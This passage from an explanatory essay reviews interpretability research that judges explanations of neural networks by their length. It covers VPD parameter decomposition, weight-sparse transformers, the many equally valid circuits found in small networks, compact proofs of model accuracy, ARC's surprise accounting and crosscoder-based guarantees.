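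Many of the parts have recognisable roles. For example, one responds to the word "it" and another to newlines. Two others work together to make the model attend to the most recent tokens, and they do this across several attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one of the pair, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing most other parts of the same matrix changed little. A description organised by heads would have split this mechanism across several entries.

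### A lookup table made of weights

Using few components per input isn't enough to make a decomposition good. Bushnaq and colleagues give a counterexample that reproduces the network's outputs on the training data exactly, using one component per input. Each training input has its own component, which produces the network's output on that input and is marked as the only one that matters there. One leftover component is added so that they all sum to the original weights.

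The result has nothing to do with how the network works. We could build it from the inputs and outputs alone, and it wouldn't help with a new input. It is a lookup table made of weights, much like the dictionary with one entry for each list of activations. VPD's training penalises the number of parts used on each input, as well as parts that are used often. Both penalties would favour the lookup table.

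VPD excludes the lookup table with a test of faithfulness. Removing any combination of the parts that don't matter for an input, wholly or partly, must not change the output. The lookup table would fail if most of these parts were left in place, because the components invented for other inputs would interfere with the output. The test also detects two parts that cancel each other out. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as important.

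There are far too many combinations to test them all, so during training VPD tests some at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible. This search is the "adversarial" step.

The test also seems to prevent feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half to four times the original number of available parts, and it always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them (counted slightly differently from above). They compared it with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation using a few active features. When given larger dictionaries, transcoders used nearly all the added features.

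### What the short description leaves out

The decomposition only partly passes its own test. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the adversarial search for longer and measured how far the outputs moved from the original network's. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original network |
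|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

So removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant parts severely damages the output. Bushnaq and colleagues want the decomposition to be more robust to such removals, but not completely robust, because a thorough search can find combinations of practically idle parts whose tiny effects add up. They don't know how much robustness is enough, but they suggest requiring it for the removals that a researcher might realistically make. This is reasonable, but it makes the length of the explanation depend on a tolerance, just as the loan rules that qualified depended on whether the limit on disagreement was 1% or 2%.

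The short description also loses accuracy without an adversary. The original network has a prediction loss of 2.71, where lower is better. Keeping only the parts with some importance for each token raises the loss to 2.94, which the original network reached after about 12% of its training. Keeping all the parts gives a loss that the original network reached after 82% of its training. Much of what the network learned later in training therefore depends on parts that the short description omits.

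VPD needed fewer parts than transcoders for the same accuracy when each method used its standard training objective, but not when the objectives matched. To measure how coherent the parts were, Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several inputs that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. After they discarded very low importance scores, VPD's parts did about as well as those of transcoders trained with the standard objective, and better than those of transcoders trained, like VPD, to reproduce the network's final output.

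VPD's parts were thus no more coherent than those of the transcoders it had outperformed on sparsity and accuracy, but more coherent than those of transcoders with an objective similar to its own. This only weakly supports treating sparsity at a given accuracy as a guide to coherence. The test is also limited, since a judge can notice that some inputs share a theme without being able to predict what the network will do with them. The researchers also changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing a single part by hand, which is better evidence that the parts are useful.

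Optimisation also exposed a weakness in the measure of simplicity. Some rank-one parts turned out to perform two unrelated functions, one when their input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. Merging two functions that never occur together leaves the number of active parts per token unchanged, so minimising that number doesn't favour keeping them separate. The penalty on parts that are used often is meant to correct this, but Bushnaq and colleagues say there may be other failures they haven't found.

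The VPD paper describes the length that its method minimises as "merely a proxy measure". VPD shortens the list of weights that matter on an input, but the goal is a short description of the whole computation, including the non-linear steps in which the parts interact. The paper has no general measure of how simple a part's computation is.

### Training networks to have small circuits

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to explain, instead of searching for a short explanation of an existing one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

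They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it, replacing the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit could do the task nearly perfectly on its own, and the network did badly without it.

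Another circuit gives better evidence that the researchers understood what they had found. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues used this explanation to predict two mistakes on new inputs that they hadn't used to find it. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should make the model close a simple list as if it were nested, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes it as if it were simple. The model made both mistakes, and ordinary networks of similar ability also made the second.

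But a smaller circuit wasn't always easier to work out. In a simplified diagram, the bracket circuit has 4 connections, fewer than the string circuit, yet Gao and colleagues were less confident of their account of it and merged some redundant parts by hand. Its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, compared with 41 for the string circuit, and the researchers thought it would be difficult to trace without examples of the task. They call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". They interpreted just three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

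Their results also show why we need to distinguish the length of a model's description from the length of an explanation of what it does. For a fixed number of non-zero weights, a larger network has a longer description because it takes more bits to specify which weights are non-zero. Yet the larger networks predicted code better and had smaller circuits, so the explanations of what they do were shorter.

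*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in such networks have a meaning of their own, far more than in ordinary networks. This supports training for sparsity, but the comparison is between different networks, so it doesn't tell us whether the shorter of two explanations of the same network is better.

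Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translations between the two at each layer. Changing the quotation-mark feature in the sparse model then changed which mark the ordinary model predicted. Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

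### Many explanations of one network

Looking for the shortest explanation seems to assume that one explanation will stand out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

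Their first strategy was to find every circuit that gives the right answers by itself, and then every consistent way of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as "and" and "or". They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

The second strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for it in the network. To test a match, the researchers change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the two outputs still match. They tried only two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and the tests found 159 different ways to match one or the other to the network.

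The median number of explanations found by the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Choosing the shortest explanation doesn't solve this. Méloux and colleagues report that in their experiments neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation, and they ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node. A more detailed code could give the tied explanations different lengths, but another code might rank them differently, as happened with the two lists of loan conditions.

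This matters to someone who wants to edit the network, because they need to know which internal steps it takes. All these explanations give the right outputs, so any of them will do for predicting outputs. A stricter test of faithfulness would probably help more than a preference for short explanations. The 85 circuits only had to work with the rest of the network removed, whereas VPD's test would also require them to work with other parts partly in place.

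However, the second strategy needs a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's values, and there is a good argument for limiting how complex that map can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, then under mild conditions every algorithm matches every network perfectly. In its experiments, even untrained networks with random weights matched the chosen algorithms almost perfectly, and the maps also worked on new inputs.

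This can happen because a network's activations may still contain all the information in its input. Suppose a lender's network keeps a copy of each application in its activations. A complicated enough map could compute the result of the three-condition loan rules from that copy, making the network appear to follow the rules even if it never applies them. To prevent this, we have to restrict the map or count its length as part of the explanation. Gauderis and colleagues count its length by including the translation method in their bound.

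But the restriction doesn't have to be on bits. Researchers often allow only linear maps, which compute weighted sums. A linear map from 768 activations to 768 values can contain about 590,000 numbers, while the non-linear map "multiply the first activation by the second" fits on one line. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends linear maps if there is reason to think the network represents the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, it says, researchers may have to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity case by case.

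### A short description of something huge

Lee Sharkey, a co-author of the work on MDL for SAEs and of both parameter decomposition papers, proposed a three-stage research agenda in 2024. Researchers first break a network into parts (a mathematical description), then label what the parts do (a semantic description), and finally test predictions based on the labels. Ayonrinde and colleagues place their work in the first stage.

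One critic of this agenda asked what is supposed to have a short description. If the goal is just to describe a network in fewer bits, we could train a smaller network. Sharkey replied that the description should cover the network together with its behaviour on a dataset. A smaller network with the same abilities would probably pack the same computations more tightly, so a description of its behaviour would be about as long. He accepted that, for the network alone, an SAE is a longer description than a list of neurons.

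The critic answered that everything then depends on what counts as a part, when a part is active, and how we compress the list of active parts. Sharkey had no formal definition. He also said that he should have written "description" instead of "explanation", because an explanation also needs the semantic stage. The bit counts for SAEs and VPD cover only the mathematical stage, so the length of a label doesn't affect them.

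Another objection was that a description can be short relative to a huge model and still be very long. A full account of a 10-terabyte model might take about 10 terabytes, or 10 million books as long as *Moby-Dick*. If using human concepts made the account 100 times shorter, it would still fill 100,000 books. This worry seems realistic, because the VPD catalogue is about as long as the weights it describes.

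Sharkey replied that AI systems could do most of the reading, and that how much we need to understand depends on the purpose. Checking a model for deception might involve only 0.0001% of the network, while other uses might require nearly all of it. By the critic's figures, 0.0001% of the uncompressed account is ten books, which a person could read. The critic agreed that AI could plausibly do the reading, but still argued that "sparse" and "short" don't mean small in absolute terms.

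Both replies depend on more than length. Someone who needs only ten books out of 10 million has to be able to find them and understand them without the rest, which requires something like local decodability. If language models read the explanation instead, they have to be able to apply it reliably. In experiments by Kutomanov and by Petty and colleagues, models became less accurate as the lists of rules grew, even though those lists were tiny compared with a catalogue of millions of numbers.

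## Should we count the length of the description or of the argument that it is right?

Sharkey wanted a short description of a network together with its behaviour on a dataset. The network's code and weights already provide one. They determine the output for every input, so there are no exceptions to list. Spread over enough inputs, the length of the weights becomes negligible, as does the length of an SAE's dictionary. But nobody would say that the weights explain why the network gives good answers.

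One response is to shorten the argument that the description is right, instead of the description itself. Suppose someone claims that a lender's model never refuses an applicant who has a high income and no defaults. The weights determine whether this is true, but if we had only the weights, we would have to run the model on every such application to find out. On this view, an explanation is useful if it lets us establish the claim with less work.

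Jason Gross, who works on software verification and interpretability, told Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) that he aims to compress the record of running the network on every input, rather than the network. So an explanation can be larger than the network and still succeed. For instance, a sparse autoencoder can make the description of a network longer but reduce how much has to be worked through on each input.

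### Proving accuracy without testing every input

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a task small enough to test every possible input. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs.

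Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that reads a model's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights. Writing out every step of the program's run on one model completes the proof for that model, so the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

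Testing every input is a proof of this kind, which is extremely long but gives the exact accuracy. At the other extreme, it takes no work to prove that the accuracy is at least 0%. Someone who doesn't understand the model can still test some of the inputs, but testing half of them can guarantee an accuracy of at most 50%. An explanation has to guarantee a higher accuracy for the same amount of work.

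The researchers found that the models pay more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy whatever they attend to. Gross told Filan that the first big reduction in proof length needs only one part of this explanation, that the model gets the right answer by attending to a single number. Gross and colleagues proved that if a model is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it is also right on the inputs that combine them. The program then has to check a number of cases proportional to 64³ instead of 64⁴. Even shorter proofs avoid checking these cases by finding the worst case for each part of the network separately.

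| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Find the worst case for each part separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Do that and also simplify the attention calculation | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

Checking the simpler inputs takes about as much computation as testing four of the 16.8 million inputs directly. The saving is greater for larger tasks. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, testing every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3 did, but the same proof method took less than two minutes and guaranteed at least 88.4% accuracy.

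### Does understanding shorten the proof?

Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of writing the proof and found that shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. To test whether understanding helps shorten a proof, they estimated how many free parameters each proof leaves unexplained. Proofs that left fewer unexplained were shorter. Testing every input leaves about 2³⁰ unexplained parameters, while the shorter proofs leave between 2¹² and 2¹⁴.

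The correlation between proof length and the number of unexplained parameters is weaker evidence than it looks. Both increase with how much of the network's behaviour the proof has to check case by case, so they would tend to correlate even if neither had much to do with how well anyone understands the network.

A comparison between models is more convincing. Some of the proofs treat the attention calculation as if it depended on a single direction, roughly the size of each number. This simplification is more accurate for some of the 151 models than for others. When Gross and colleagues applied proofs of the same length to all the models, they got better guarantees for the models that fitted the simplification better. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantee. So at a fixed length, a stronger guarantee is evidence of greater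 faithfulness.

The main obstacle is small, patternless errors. Suppose a simplification leaves 100 errors of 0.01 each. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. But a proof has to allow for them all having the same sign, which gives a total of 1. The errors compound when one calculation feeds into another. When the researchers simplified each of the matrices behind the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee was useless. They suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors stay small.

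### Two harder tasks

Those networks had no multilayer perceptron, the part of a transformer that does most of its non-linear computation. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that have one in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. These networks add two numbers and start again from 0 at 59, as a clock does at 12, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the multilayer perceptron and what comes out, but they had confirmed the description by trying every input, and a description that needs such a check doesn't shorten the proof.

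Yip and colleagues found that the layer's 512 neurons approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, k is a frequency that the network has learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum, so the network can use it to score answers. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the rectangles together approximate the area under the curve.

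Mathematicians can bound the error of such an approximation using the widths and positions of the rectangles. The bound holds for all inputs, and the time to compute it grows with the number of neurons rather than the number of inputs. For the four frequencies in the main network, the proven bounds on relative error range from 48% to 70%, while the actual errors range from 3% to 5%.

The guarantee is thus more than ten times too pessimistic. Yip and colleagues count anything below 100% as informative, but they also report that a naive bound gives 85%. Of 151 networks, 100 had neurons that fitted the expected pattern of frequencies. Among those 100, the median guarantee was 40% in the cases where the approximation was accurate, slightly less than half the naive bound. This is good evidence that the integral describes something real, although the guarantee covers only the layer's approximation,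 not the accuracy of the whole network.

The integral also left out a weaker second frequency in each neuron. It explained 86% of the variation in the network's final scores, while a formula without one of the integral's scaling factors explained 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to this second frequency, which helps when the main one barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

Proofs can also help researchers choose between rival explanations. Two teams had differently explained networks that combine permutations, such as two successive rearrangements of five objects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024) found structure that both teams had missed and turned their own explanation into a proof. The proof ran three times as fast as testing every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the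 networks. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

This favours the new explanation, but less decisively than a failed prediction would. Wu and colleagues wrote the proofs for all three, and a true explanation may yield no guarantee simply because nobody has found the right proof. That may also be why 55% of the networks lack a strong guarantee.

### Counting surprise

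The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, funded the first study of compact proofs but doubts that proofs will ever cover large networks. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), ARC argues that a proof must account for every way parts of a network could interact, including ways that don't matter. It also argues that proving a lack of structure is very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros. ARC would assume that they are until someone points out a pattern, and calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic explanation.

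A heuristic explanation of the networks that pick the largest number gave a figure much closer to their true accuracy than the proofs did. But that figure is an estimate, so the true accuracy could be lower.

To compare such explanations, ARC proposes "surprise accounting":

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The first term counts, in bits, the coincidences that the explanation points out. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we know about them. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its upper and lower halves take the same eight true-or-false inputs, and an OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

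| What we notice | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output could be TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is one bit per input. The final gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three of its four possible pairs of inputs. Noticing this reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits per input. Specifying the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits and hardly reduces the surprise by itself. But combined with the seven matching pairs of AND and OR gates, the pattern implies that the lower half of the circuit always gives the opposite of the upper half. One half must therefore give TRUE, so the final OR always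 does too.

The formula resembles the two-part code, but surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and measures how much we have to notice about it before its behaviour stops being surprising. If we only want to describe the 256 outputs, "always TRUE" is enough and takes about one bit in a suitable code. That is much shorter than 23 bits, but it doesn't explain why this particular circuit behaves that way.

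The choice of code still matters. Noticing the final OR takes one bit because ARC assumes that the gate could only have been AND or OR. With four equally likely kinds of gate, it would take two bits, and so would each of the seven matching pairs, for a total of 31 bits. The best explanation would still rank first by a wide margin, but the two middle rows differ by only 0.08 bits, so a slightly different way of counting could reverse their order.

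ARC also suggests when to stop looking. If the total surprise matches the amount of optimisation that went into the behaviour, we have no reason to expect a better explanation. This works for the circuit because we know that its designer chose the upper half at random and then made the lower half its negation. It is much harder to say how much optimisation went into one behaviour of a trained network.

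### When the explanation is longer than the system

If explanations were always smaller than the models they explain, we could hope to search for both together during training. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Paul Christiano gives a counterexample using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Some patterns, such as the five-cell glider, travel across the grid, so they can produce correlations between events in different places.

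Christiano estimates that the rules take perhaps 200 bits to describe. But some correlation might exist only because of a particular pattern of 250 cells. At one bit per cell, describing that pattern alone takes 250 bits, so an explanation can be longer than the system it explains.

This depends on writing the pattern out cell by cell. Given the rules and the correlation, a short program could find the pattern by trying every candidate, though the search might take an extremely long time. The same method could find a theorem's shortest proof.

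Christiano avoids the problem by limiting the computation used in the search rather than the length of the result. A glider can cause a noticeable correlation only if gliders often appear by chance. So if we spend as much computation searching random patterns as the model spends simulating random cells, we should find gliders about as quickly as they appear in the simulation. For trained networks, he conjectures that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model.

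The proposal seems right for patterns that arise directly from random cells. A glider fits in a 3 × 3 square. If cells are alive or dead with equal probability, a particular arrangement of nine cells turns up once in 2⁹, or 512, places. A particular arrangement of 250 cells turns up once in 2²⁵⁰, or about 10⁷⁵, places, so no feasible simulation would contain it by chance, and it would cause no correlation that needs explaining.

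A large pattern could also grow out of smaller ones over many steps. Running the simulation would produce it, but we would still have to identify it, among everything else on the grid, as the cause of the correlation. If testing each candidate takes as long as a full simulation, the search could take vastly more computation than the model. The proposal therefore needs a fast way to test candidates as well as to generate them. ARC presents the conjecture only as plausible and says that neither a strong argument nor a clear counterexample is known.

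### Beyond toy models

Researchers wrote the first compact proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a more automatic method based on crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but use one set of features to rebuild the activations of several layers. The proof first assumes that the crosscoder is an exact account of the network, then puts an upper bound on the resulting error, layer by layer. Part of the error comes from interactions between features, because the method is meant to handle each feature separately.

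So far, the method has produced useful guarantees only for single layers. Its guarantee for a whole model is worthless, even for the main test model, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The experiments did show how to reduce the interactions. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for about 30% of the total input from features to a neuron. A training penalty on the other features raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy.

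Scaling these proofs is therefore still an open problem. Gross told Filan that he had found no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, and he is interested in combining proofs for the structured parts of a network with sampling for the rest. ARC has worked on estimates instead of proofs. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, ARC aims to make predictions that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling.

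### Who reads the proof?

Even the shortest proofs about a model that finds the largest of four numbers involve about two million arithmetic operations. Someone checking one operation per second would need 24 days nonstop. People read the general argument and leave the calculation to a computer, so the number of operations measures the computer's work, not the reader's. For example, the integral used for modular addition greatly reduces the number of cases to check, but it only helps readers who know some calculus.

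The crosscoder experiments also suggest that a network can become easier to prove things about without becoming easier to read. The penalty made the network's computation much easier to attribute to single features, but language-model labels for the features were about as accurate as before. With the penalty, the labels correctly identified 88% of the examples that activated a feature and 92% of those that didn't, compared with 90% and 91% without it.

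Christiano doesn't expect explanations of this kind to be readable. For GPT-3, he considers an explanation with up to 175 billion parameters, which he says is much too large for a person to understand. Gross wants a target that an automated system can't satisfy by cheating. Proofs offer some protection, since a false explanation can't yield a false guarantee, but an automated search for short proofs could still favour explanations that only a computer can use.

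### Does proof length depend on the formal system?

A proof's length can depend enormously on the rules of proof. Kurt Gödel observed in 1936 that some theorems have far shorter proofs in a stronger logical system. Some proof-checking software accepts the result of running a program as a single step, so the proof that tests all 16.8 million inputs could fit on one line. Gross therefore says we should either use a first-order system, a comparatively restricted kind of logic, or count the time it takes to check the proof.

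Checking time is the more stable measure. It still depends on what counts as one step, but no ordinary choice of step would cancel a four-million-fold difference. A different choice could easily reverse the ranking of proofs that differ by a factor of two, as many of the shorter ones do.

Counting only the operations the program runs also leaves a loophole. The program could check whether the weights are those of one particular model and, if so, return an accuracy of 99.9%. This would take very few operations, but the argument that the program is right would then have to establish that model's accuracy, perhaps by testing every input. Gross and colleagues don't count the argument because any reasonable one is much shorter than the list of the model's weights. That is fair for proofs people write by hand, but an automated search for the shortest proof would have to count the argument too.
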